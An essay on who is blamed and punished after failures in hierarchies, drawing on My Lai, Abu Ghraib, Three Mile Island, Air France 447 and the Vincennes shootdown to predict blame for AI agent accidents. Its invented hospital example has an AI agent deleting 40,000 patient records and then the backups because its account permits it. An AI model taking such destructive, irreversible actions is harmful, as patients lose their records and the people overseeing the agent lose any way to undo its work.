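# Who is blamed when hierarchical systems fail, and what that predicts for AI accidents

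## Blame, punishment and liability, and the levels they can reach

After a serious failure in a military, the penalty can fall on the person at the controls, the officers above them, the officials who bought the equipment, the firm that built it, or nobody. Inquiries, courts and newspapers have recorded in detail who was penalized and how. The record for AI accidents is much shorter. Companies now use AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running code or changing files, and one error can destroy data or damage a stranger's network. These companies have hierarchies too. An employee uses the agent, a manager supervises the employee, the company bought the agent from a supplier, and often another firm trained the model inside it. The military record may therefore help predict who will be blamed when such a system does serious harm, although blame often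 doesn't fall where it should.

### Causing, blaming, punishing and paying

After an accident, "responsible" can mean several things, and they often apply to different parties: the one whose act caused the harm, the one the public blames, the one an authority punishes, and the one a court, contract or insurer makes pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which a person is at fault for a harm under three conditions: the person's act caused the harm, the person made harm unduly likely by that act (on purpose or through negligence), and the harm was of the kind that the act made likely. When computers are involved, different people often meet the first two conditions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that a programmer or designer typically made the faulty decision, while a user performed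 the act that set off the harm.

An invented example shows how far this can go. A hospital clerk asks an AI agent to remove duplicate patient files before an inspection. The agent misjudges which files are duplicates, deletes 40,000 records, and then deletes the backups, because its account has permission to do so. Six people or firms could take the blame:

- the clerk, who approved the agent's plan without reading all of it;
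- the records manager, who told staff to use the agent and set the deadline;
- the head of IT, who gave the agent's account power over the backups;
- the hospital, which put the product to use without a trial on dummy data;
- the software company that sold the hospital the agent;
- the AI company that trained the model on which the agent runs.

The clerk's instruction directly caused the deletion. Newspapers might still blame the AI company, the hospital might dismiss the head of IT, and the software company's insurer might pay the patients, without any of them contradicting the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study that found a similar split between blame and payment. The study's respondents held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

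### The four levels

| Level in a military | Counterpart in an AI accident | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the person who directly runs or supervises the system when it fails | User: the person who gives the AI system its task | The clerk |
| Commander: anyone in the chain of command above the operator, from the unit's leader to the top general or minister | Manager | The records manager |
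| Procurer: the officials who specify, buy and approve equipment for service | Deployer: the organisation that puts the AI system to use or offers it to others | The head of IT, the hospital, the software company |
| Contractor: the private firm that designs, builds or maintains the equipment | Developer: the company that trains the model | The AI company |

The match is close at the lower levels but loose at the top. The software company is a deployer because it offers the agent to others, but to the hospital it looks like a contractor. A developer that sells its own agent directly is also a deployer.

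A sanction is any formal penalty, from a letter of reprimand to prison. Militaries can impose the lighter ones without a trial or proof of a crime. A reprimand, retraining or removal from a post counts as administrative action. Relief of command removes an officer from a command post, with or without a further penalty. A court-martial is a criminal trial under military law. The doctrine of command responsibility can make superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Theodore Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, wrote in *With great authority comes great accountability* (2013) that accountability differs from discipline in that a leader can lose a post because the mission failed, without any criminal neglect of duty.

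### The problem of many hands

Each of the six parties in the hospital can truthfully say that the other five contributed to the outcome. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

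*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) starts from the usual criteria, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Few members of a large organisation meet these criteria for a whole disaster, but Thompson thinks investigators can identify responsible individuals more often than they usually suppose. One way is to describe the outcome more narrowly. For example, someone may have skipped a safety precaution in drilling a well, even if no individual caused the environmental harm from the massive oil spill that followed. Another way is to be stricter about accepting ignorance as an excuse. Some patterns of error are so common that a competent executive should plan for them, even without foreseeing what a particular crew would do. In the hospital case, investigators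 could easily identify who gave the agent power over the backups, even though they could not name one person who lost the records.

Even so, blaming individuals does not account for all of the harm, because the harm exceeds the sum of what they did. Thompson argues that blaming only the organisation does not solve this, since it condemns or excuses all members equally, whatever each of them did. The ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" does not solve it either, because it often ends the search for others who were responsible. Political leaders who take responsibility in this way typically suffer few consequences, so a general's public acceptance of responsibility is not a sanction.

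Whether anyone is named depends a good deal on the inquiry. The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual in its 567-page report. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, also did not assign specific blame, but it traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies. The inquiry into the financial crisis that began in 2007 named so many culprits that dissenting members complained that "when everything is important, nothing is". These cases show that a finding of "no individual at fault" can reflect the politics of an inquiry as much as the facts of the failure, but Thompson only sketches them, and three inquiries cannot show how often inquiries fail to single anyone out.

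### The moral crumple zone

A rival idea is that blame falls on whoever was nearest to the failure, rather than dissolving. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. Elish based the concept on two accidents.

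On 28 March 1979 a relief valve jammed open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away while the controls indicated that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators, who thought there was too much water in the system, shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error.

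The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that operator action was the major factor in making the accident serious, but not that it was the fundamental cause. Training was poor and the written procedures were confusing. Thirteen months earlier, after a similar incident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed. The commission attributed these shortcomings to the utility, the suppliers and the federal regulator. Elish counts its report among the sources that singled out the operators, because it also stated that the equipment was good enough "except for human failures". That seems a little unfair to the commission, since "human failures" can include those of managers and regulators, and Elish's evidence from newspapers is stronger.

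The formal penalties did not follow the headlines:

- In January 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, fined the utility, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000 and held to its view that management controls had been inadequate. Without a legal cap the fine would have been $717,000.
- In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one criminal count, which concerned leak tests and not the meltdown. According to the ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, it paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency planning. One operator had told investigators that supervisors told him to fudge the leak reports.
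- In January 1986 the plant's owners disciplined a top manager and 16 other employees for falsifying leak records before the accident. The penalties ran from written reprimands to the loss of two weeks' pay, and nobody lost a job, the Los Angeles Times' *TMI Cites 17 for Disaster* reported.

Elish's other accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators listed several factors,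 including training and the feedback the controls gave the crew, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Elish attributes part of this focus on the pilots to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot.

The courts eventually moved the blame upwards, to the companies. In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In Feinberg's terms, the companies met the condition of fault but not the condition of cause. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court reversed the ruling, held the two companies solely culpable and convicted both of corporate manslaughter.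 Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that each must pay €225,000, the legal maximum and about as much as either earns in a few minutes, and that both plan to appeal. The pilots had died in the crash, so no authority could have punished them.

In both accidents, early public blame fell on the operators, while the main formal penalties went to companies and were small. This does not refute Elish, who wrote about perceptions of blame and set legal liability aside. But Elish also expected such perceptions to influence official reports and formal rules, and the evidence for that from these two cases is mixed.

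Elish does not claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had already found the fault, which the technician at the machine could not have seen. Moral crumple zones should therefore be most common after sudden, heavily publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

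*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine and a nurse is blamed for not catching the error, because checking the chatbot has become the nurse's job. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) provides some experimental support, finding that people shift responsibility onto the human member of an AI-human team.

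### Four rival expectations

Elish's account suggests that blame moves down to the operator. If so, the most junior person involved would typically receive the heaviest sanctions, even when an inquiry finds that the equipment misled them. Tom Galvin (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, quotes a phrase for the unfairness soldiers see in this: "different spanks for different ranks".

Blame may instead rise one or two steps and stop at the unit commander. Richard argues that commanders must answer for results because they can open investigations, discipline subordinates and start proceedings to discharge them. After instructors at an Air Force training base in Texas committed sexual misconduct, the service relieved one squadron commander and one group commander and took administrative action against six more. Blame may stop there partly because, as Galvin notes, military leaders rotate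 so quickly that few are still in post when their decisions turn out badly.

A third possibility is that blame reaches the procurers and contractors, as it reached the makers of the Therac-25 and, after 17 years, Airbus. This will probably happen mostly where investigators can identify a specific defect that someone knew about before the accident. It will probably also take the longest, because the relevant decisions may have been made decades earlier and the firms can afford to appeal.

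Blame may also fall on nobody, as we would expect from the problem of many hands. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call a harm for which no one can be blamed a "culpability gap". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an automated rescue system that misses a casualty, and no designer, operator or commander can be held to account.

One accident can fit several of these expectations at different times. Flight 447 seemed to fit the first in 2012, the last after the 2023 acquittal, and the third in 2026. A fair comparison of cases therefore requires knowing who was sanctioned at each level, how severely, and how long after the failure. It also requires knowing the stated offence, because a list of everyone punished over Three Mile Island would include 17 employees whose offence was false record-keeping.

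### What famous cases can and cannot support

Well-documented failures are not a random sample of failures. An accident usually gets a long public inquiry because many people died, the victims' families persisted, or somebody leaked the story. The incident that prompted the supplier's warning before Three Mile Island did no serious damage, and few people outside the industry would have heard of it without the later meltdown. This selection probably biases the evidence in two opposing ways. If moral crumple zones form around sudden and publicised accidents, famous cases will overstate how often operators take the blame. But fame also brings lawyers, journalists and second inquiries, which push blame upwards, so the same cases may overstate how often companies and senior officials are held responsible. Percentages based on these cases would therefore mean little, and the cases are better evidence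 of how blame moves and what stops it.

The comparison with companies also has limits. A military can try its members in its own criminal courts and imprison them for neglect of duty. A hospital cannot, but in many countries it can dismiss a clerk quickly and with little process, so the most common penalty for a user may be the loss of a job, which often leaves no public record. Companies also rely more on contracts to allocate liability. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, providers of AI systems disclaim downstream harms and let liability shift to users and contractors, so the parties may have settled who pays before anything goes wrong. And a company has no equivalent of the unit commander in Richard's sense, an officer whom the institution expects to answer for everything that happens in the unit. The records manager in the hospital probably did not choose the agent, could not change its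 permissions, and may never have agreed to answer for what it did.

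## My Lai and Abu Ghraib

Unlike most accidents, the failures at My Lai in 1968 and Abu Ghraib in 2003 were crimes. Investigators documented failures at every level from private to general, and lawyers could already use the doctrine of command responsibility against those at the top. Yet almost everyone sent to prison was low-ranking, while senior officers received administrative action or no sanction.

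### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed unarmed civilians in Son My, a village in South Vietnam. The Nation (2018) reports 504 dead, mostly women, children and old men, in the hamlets of My Lai and My Khe. The soldiers at My Lai belonged to Charlie Company, under Captain Ernest Medina, and Lieutenant William Calley led one of its platoons. Medina's superiors were Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, whose task force carried out the operation; Colonel Oran Henderson, who commanded the brigade; and Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the Americal Division.

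Reports of the killings lost most of their content as they moved up the chain of command. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had tried to stop the killings, reported them. ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969* recounts that Barker dismissed the matter, and that a second investigation produced a two-page memo attributing about 20 civilian deaths to artillery and gunships. Koster had reasons to doubt this account. The day's figures showed 128 enemy dead but only three captured weapons. He had heard a watered-down version of Thompson's report, and a month later he learned of a Viet Cong leaflet alleging a massacre of some 500 civilians. He made inquiries but never secured a full investigation.

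The story reached the press in late 1969, and the Army appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to find out how it had stayed hidden. His report, which he delivered in March 1970, identified 28 officers who had suppressed, omitted or lied about what they knew. Extracts on Famous Trials, an online archive of court documents, show how specific it was. For example, it found that Medina never established what had killed 24 people whose bodies he admitted seeing on a trail, and that he gave misleading testimony. Military Wiki counts 14 officers, including Koster, whom the Army charged over the cover-up. The main outcomes were:

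- **Calley:** a court-martial sentenced him to life in prison for murder, and he went free after three and a half years.
- **Medina:** a court-martial acquitted him.
- **Henderson:** a court-martial acquitted him in December 1971.
- **Koster:** the Army dropped its criminal charges in January 1971 and demoted him that May.

Koster's case shows most clearly that a senior officer could be punished for failing to investigate the murders properly. On that ground alone, Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor cancelled Koster's temporary rank of major general, put a letter of censure in his file and withdrew a medal. Resor called him "free of personal culpability with respect to the murders themselves." Time's *A Star Is Lost* reported that the criminal charges had failed for lack of evidence that he intended a cover-up. His fellow officers thought even the demotion unfair, because he had followed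 an old Army practice of protecting his men. Koster appealed to two later secretaries, an Army review board and finally the federal Court of Claims, which left the sanctions in place in an opinion by Judge Bennett.

Nobody above Koster received a sanction. Peers delivered his report to the Army's chief of staff, General William Westmoreland, who later recommended the penalties for Koster. Westmoreland had commanded all American forces in Vietnam at the time of the massacre. The Nation argues that the inquiry shielded him. The outcome alone can't prove that, but an inquiry that reports to a former commander of the troops involved is poorly suited to investigating commanders above the division level.

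### What command responsibility requires

The modern doctrine dates from the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945 while his troops murdered civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. An American military commission sentenced him to death without proof that he had ordered the crimes, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand. The court reasoned, in a passage reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the law of war depends on commanders controlling their troops, and that its protection of civilians and prisoners would largely fail if commanders could neglect this duty with impunity.

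Lawyers still dispute whether the commission found that Yamashita knew of the crimes or only that he should have known. The rule they usually draw from the case covers both. By the time of the My Lai trials, the US Army had adopted a version of this rule. It makes a commander responsible if he "has actual knowledge, or should have knowledge," through reports or other means, of a war crime and fails to take reasonable steps.

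Medina's prosecutors quoted that rule but argued for a narrower one. In their *Prosecution Brief on the Law of Principals*, available on Famous Trials, they conceded that a commander is a criminal only if he "knowingly" takes part or "knowingly fails to intervene" when he could have done so. The judge's instruction to the jury also required actual knowledge. The trial therefore depended on what Medina knew at particular times that morning. According to Judge Howard's summary of the evidence, the prosecution contended that Medina was in or near the village from shortly after 7:30, had radio contact with his platoons and realised by 10:30 at the latest that his men were killing noncombatants. He gave no ceasefire order until late in the morning, and more civilians died in between.

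The defence answered that Medina had stayed at a command post west of the village. It said he took the few bodies he saw for victims of artillery and gunships, and could attribute the shooting to his men's orders to kill livestock. By the defence's account, he ordered the men to stop when he realised they were out of control, but by then the victims were dead. This was a complete defence under the actual-knowledge test if the jury believed it or even had a reasonable doubt, though he might still have been convicted under a "should have known" test.

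Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, returned to the broader test for military commanders. A prosecutor must show that:

1. the commander had effective control of the forces;
2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to;
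4. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent it, stop it or refer it to the authorities.

The third element is narrower for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The United States has not joined the treaty, and many member states have not copied the article closely. Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* counts at least 16 of 123 member states that have adopted all or many of the article's requirements for commanders. The Army lawyer Michael Smidt (2000) wrote in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond* that international law arguably demands more of commanders than American courts-martial do, and he recommended that Congress amend the military's criminal code.

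Suppose a general approves harsh interrogation methods, leaves a prison short of trained guards and never visits it, but orders no abuse. The guards then beat prisoners. The general had control, and the guards committed a crime, but knowing that a prison is badly run is different from knowing that guards are beating people in it. Without proof that the general knew about the beatings, the prosecution would fail under the instruction in Medina's trial.

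Article 28 gives the prosecutor more ways to establish a superior's liability. A 2005 Human Rights Watch report cites the view that a court may infer knowledge from how widespread, severe or notorious the crimes were. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* adds that superiors can be liable if they fail to keep themselves informed. The doctrine is not strict liability, however, and requires only steps within the superior's power. The actual-knowledge test, by contrast, gives a commander who never asks what subordinates are doing a better defence than one who does.

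### Abu Ghraib

In late 2003 American soldiers guarding Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, beat, stripped and sexually humiliated detainees and photographed themselves doing it. Another soldier gave Army investigators the photographs in January 2004, and they became public that April. Salon's *Prosecutions and convictions* (2006) listed nine convictions by March 2006. Courts-martial convicted two dog handlers later that year. Fox News and the University of Notre Dame's *Who was punished?* record several of the outcomes below.

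| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Graner | Guard | 10 years in prison |
| Ivan Frederick | Guard | 8 years in prison (8½ in some reports) |
| Lynndie England | Clerk | 3 years in prison |
| Jeremy Sivits | Driver | 1 year in prison |
| Roman Krol | Intelligence soldier | 10 months in prison |
| Armin Cruz | Intelligence soldier | 8 months in prison |
| Sabrina Harman | Guard | 6 months in prison |
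| Javal Davis | Guard | 6 months in prison |
| Megan Ambuhl | Guard | Discharge, no prison |
| Michael Smith | Dog handler | 179 days in prison |
| Santos Cardona | Dog handler | 90 days' hard labour, no prison |
| Lt. Col. Steven Jordan | Head of the interrogation centre | Reprimand, later cancelled |
| Col. Thomas Pappas | Commander, military intelligence brigade | Relief of command, reprimand, $8,000 fine |
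| Brig. Gen. Janis Karpinski | Commander, military police brigade | Relief of command, demotion to colonel, reprimand |
| Lt. Gen. Ricardo Sanchez | Commander of US forces in Iraq | No sanction |
| Donald Rumsfeld | Secretary of Defense | No sanction |

Jordan was the only officer in the table to face a court-martial. In 2007 it acquitted him of the charges concerning detainees but convicted him of disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation. The Army cancelled that conviction in January 2008.

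The University of Notre Dame links the penalties for Pappas, one of the two brigade commanders, to the use of muzzled dogs in interrogation rooms, which was his own decision. The Army upheld allegations of dereliction of duty and shoplifting against Karpinski, the other commander, and only the first concerned the prison. Rumsfeld told Congress in May 2004 that he took "full responsibility" and stayed in office for more than two years afterwards, which fits the ritual that Thompson described.

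The Army had not trained some of the convicted soldiers for the work they were doing. Slate notes that Sivits had trained as a truck driver and England as a personnel clerk, not as military police. Whoever assigned and supervised them helped set the conditions for the abuse, but that was not a crime under the doctrine as American courts-martial applied it.

### The 2006 count

Abu Ghraib could be an exception, so a wider count helps. The Detainee Abuse and Accountability Project, run by a New York University law centre and two advocacy groups, collected abuse allegations from Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo Bay, largely from the US government's own documents. "By the Numbers", the statistical core of a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2006), reports that the project had found about 330 cases and at least 460 victims by 10 April 2006.

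| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Implicated in a credible allegation | More than 600 |
| Implicated in a case that authorities investigated | About 410 |
| Sent to court-martial by commanders | 79 |
| Convicted | 54 |
| Sentenced to prison | 40 |
| Sentenced to a year or more | 10 |
| Officers among the convicted | 3 |
| Officers convicted under command responsibility | 0 |

The three officers had taken part in abuse or ordered it. One received two months in prison, another 45 days and the third no prison time. Courts-martial acquitted two other officers. In Reuters footage of the launch, a speaker for the project said command responsibility was "completely absent" from military discipline.

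The figures support that statement, but they do not show that courts-martial were lenient towards officers. About 95 percent of the military personnel under investigation were enlisted soldiers, which leaves around 20 officers. Three of those officers, or 15 percent, were convicted, compared with about 13 percent of the enlisted soldiers. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that officers avoided punishment mainly at an earlier stage, when investigators decided whose conduct to examine. Officers also do less of the guarding and questioning, so some of the imbalance would exist in any honest investigation.

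Most of the low-ranking soldiers escaped serious punishment too. Only about a third of the people in investigated cases faced any disciplinary or criminal action. Three-quarters of the prison sentences were shorter than a year, and Human Rights Watch observes that the long ones came in a few cases that the media had covered. Two detainees died at Bagram air base in Afghanistan in December 2002 after severe beatings, and investigators recommended charges against at least 27 people. By April 2006, the longest sentence in the Bagram case was five months. One soldier who admitted striking a detainee more than 30 times was demoted and honourably discharged.

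Military law helps explain this, because it lets commanders choose between a court-martial, a lighter hearing and no action. The project found more than 70 instances in which commanders chose the lighter course despite having evidence that supported prosecution. Keeping a case out of court also keeps the commander's own supervision from being examined there, although the count doesn't measure how often that was the motive. The totals are best read as estimates, because the project's organisers campaigned for accountability and the military withheld many case details.

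The pattern also appears in a Canadian case. In 1993, Canadian paratroopers tortured a Somali man to death after catching him in their compound. Smidt reports that one soldier was sentenced to five years, a sergeant-level supervisor who had told the torturers not to kill the man received a nominal sentence, and some commanders received letters of reprimand. Canada prosecuted no commander for the acts of subordinates, but it disbanded the regiment, a collective punishment that the United States did not impose after My Lai or Abu Ghraib.

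### The suit against CACI

Private interrogators from the Virginia company CACI also worked at Abu Ghraib. An Army investigation found it "highly plausible" that one of them had directed abuse with dogs. By April 2006 federal prosecutors had indicted only one civilian contractor anywhere in the detention system, a man who worked for the CIA in Afghanistan. That left a civil suit as the main way to hold CACI accountable, and former detainees filed one in June 2008.

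CACI argued that the military had controlled its actions. A district court agreed and dismissed the case in 2015, but an appeals court revived it the next year. CACI also demanded that the US government cover any judgment. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs, lists repeated motions to dismiss, several appeals and a mistrial in May 2024 in its timeline of the case, *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI*. On 12 November 2024 a second jury found the company liable for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded three Iraqis $14 million each, including $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

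The plaintiffs have since lost the verdict on a legal point unrelated to what happened in the prison. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for violations of the law of nations. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Cisco v. Doe*, that judges may not create new claims under the statute. The ruling left room for at most the three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

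The plaintiffs replied that their claims corresponded to piracy. They compared CACI to pirates who sought profit, committed cruelties and acted without a sovereign's authority, beyond the jurisdiction of any foreign state, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the case dismissed. It did not question the jury's findings of fact. The dismissal also ended the company's claim against the government, since there was no longer a judgment to cover.

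On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). For now CACI owes them nothing, 18 years after they sued. The case concerned what a contractor's staff did to people, while contractors that supply defective equipment have a separate immunity.

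### Choice and accident

One objection to calling these low-ranking soldiers scapegoats is that they chose to commit abuse. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Prison abuse ringleader gets 10 years* reported that prosecutors at Graner's trial depicted him as a sadist who enjoyed the suffering. According to The Irish Times' *US soldier gets 10 years for Iraq prisoner abuse*, Graner claimed that he had complained to superiors, who told him to "follow your order, charge on". Orders are a limited excuse in any case. In *United States v. Calley*, the 1973 appeal, one judge wanted a test more favourable to soldiers than the existing one, but even that test would have denied the excuse when almost anyone in the armed forces would have immediately recognised the order as illegal.

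The reply is right about the guards. They controlled their own actions, so they were not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense, and their prison terms are poor evidence that institutions punish operators for failures they could not prevent. But choice does not explain why Graner received ten years while the Bagram soldier kept an honourable discharge. Publicity explains that difference better. Choice also does not explain the treatment of the officers, whose supervision was a separate failure that would have needed its own investigation.

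A user who gives an AI agent a careless instruction has not chosen the harm in the way Graner did, so these cases are not grounds for predicting long prison sentences for AI accidents. Mistaken military strikes are a closer match, because the crews did not intend to hit the people they hit. Command responsibility would not apply to an ordinary AI accident, because it requires a subordinate's crime. A prosecutor would need a different charge, such as negligence.

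The difficulty of proving knowledge probably does carry over to AI accidents. The records manager in the hospital example knew about the deadline and the new software, but not that the agent was about to delete patient files. The manager could still lose the job, because dismissal and demotion require less proof than a criminal conviction, as the cases of Koster and Pappas show. Koster was demoted over warnings he received but did not properly pursue. This suggests that a manager or an AI company with an unanswered warning on file is more likely to be punished than one that created the same risk but was never warned.

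## Air defence systems that shot down the wrong aircraft

Air defence crews often have only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy, and they rely on computers to identify it. In 1988, 2003 and 2020, crews destroyed airliners and friendly military jets by mistake. The penalties ranged from nothing to 13 years in prison. They may have varied for political reasons, with states sparing their operators when they defend a shootdown as reasonable and punishing them when they need to blame it on someone's mistake.

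### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iranian military aircraft also used the airfield. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays the tracks to the crew and controls the ship's missiles. Its data tapes survived, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare them with the crew's reports. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how much the two differed.

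| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Civilian transponder code throughout | Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude just before launch | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Veering into an attack position |

The ship's crew probably first identified the airliner as a fighter because of a stray signal. Aircraft answer a warship's electronic challenge with a code, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using a particular military code. An operator challenged the airliner as it took off, but his equipment didn't follow moving targets automatically, and he left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The operator thought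 the answer came from the airliner.

The error about altitude is harder to explain. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another operator called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He may have read out the distance, which others mistook for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. One crew member also clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was not at that height until 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling.

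Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. He relied on Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, his adviser on air threats, who passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship.

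Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on its data. The crew's main error was to trust one another over correct data from Aegis, so it can't be explained by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the crew rather than Aegis. Yet Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action.

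### A withdrawn censure and two medals

The report then went to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command. He approved most of it on 5 August but added a non-punitive letter of censure for the air-threat adviser, because the adviser had failed to ensure that his information was accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* attributed this recommendation to Fogarty's panel, but the report shows it came from Crist.

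Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the letter because he considered the adviser's performance not culpable. He also argued that a non-punitive letter is supposed to be private and stay out of an officer's record, which the publicity had made impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it on 19 August, two weeks after it was issued. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the adviser as Lustig.

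Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the mistaken altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the issue, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship and not answering warnings. Crowe's view defended both Rogers, the captain, and Lustig, his adviser, because it implied that Lustig's mistake had little effect on the outcome. If Carlucci had accepted Crist's view, he could have blamed Lustig and still cleared Rogers, who had acted on what he was told.

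Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Some of Fogarty's findings make this less convincing. The ship's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the pilot probably was not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with take-off and air traffic control. Fogarty also worked for Crist, as a director at Central Command, and he cleared the admiral who had approved the engagement from the command's flagship. As in the My Lai inquiry, the investigator reported to someone whose own organisation was involved.

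The Navy decorated two of the officers most closely involved. In 1990 it awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command of the Vincennes. The Washington Post reported that Lustig had received a commendation medal and that neither citation mentioned the airliner. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

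### The missing arrow

The design of Aegis made the altitude error easier to make. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. The smaller readouts showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator in the middle of a fight had to compare readings taken at different times.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces this to decisions made in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, pressed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but the finished system didn't have one. The Navy played a small part in the design. By Jaffe's account, it reviewed a written specification and then came back for one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors, who had done their interviews before the shootdown,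 reported that crews in sea tests could work out roughly where and when the next simulated threat would appear.

A later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, suggests that Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have heard about the American aircraft, which really was descending. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of shared tracks, so this explanation remains disputed.

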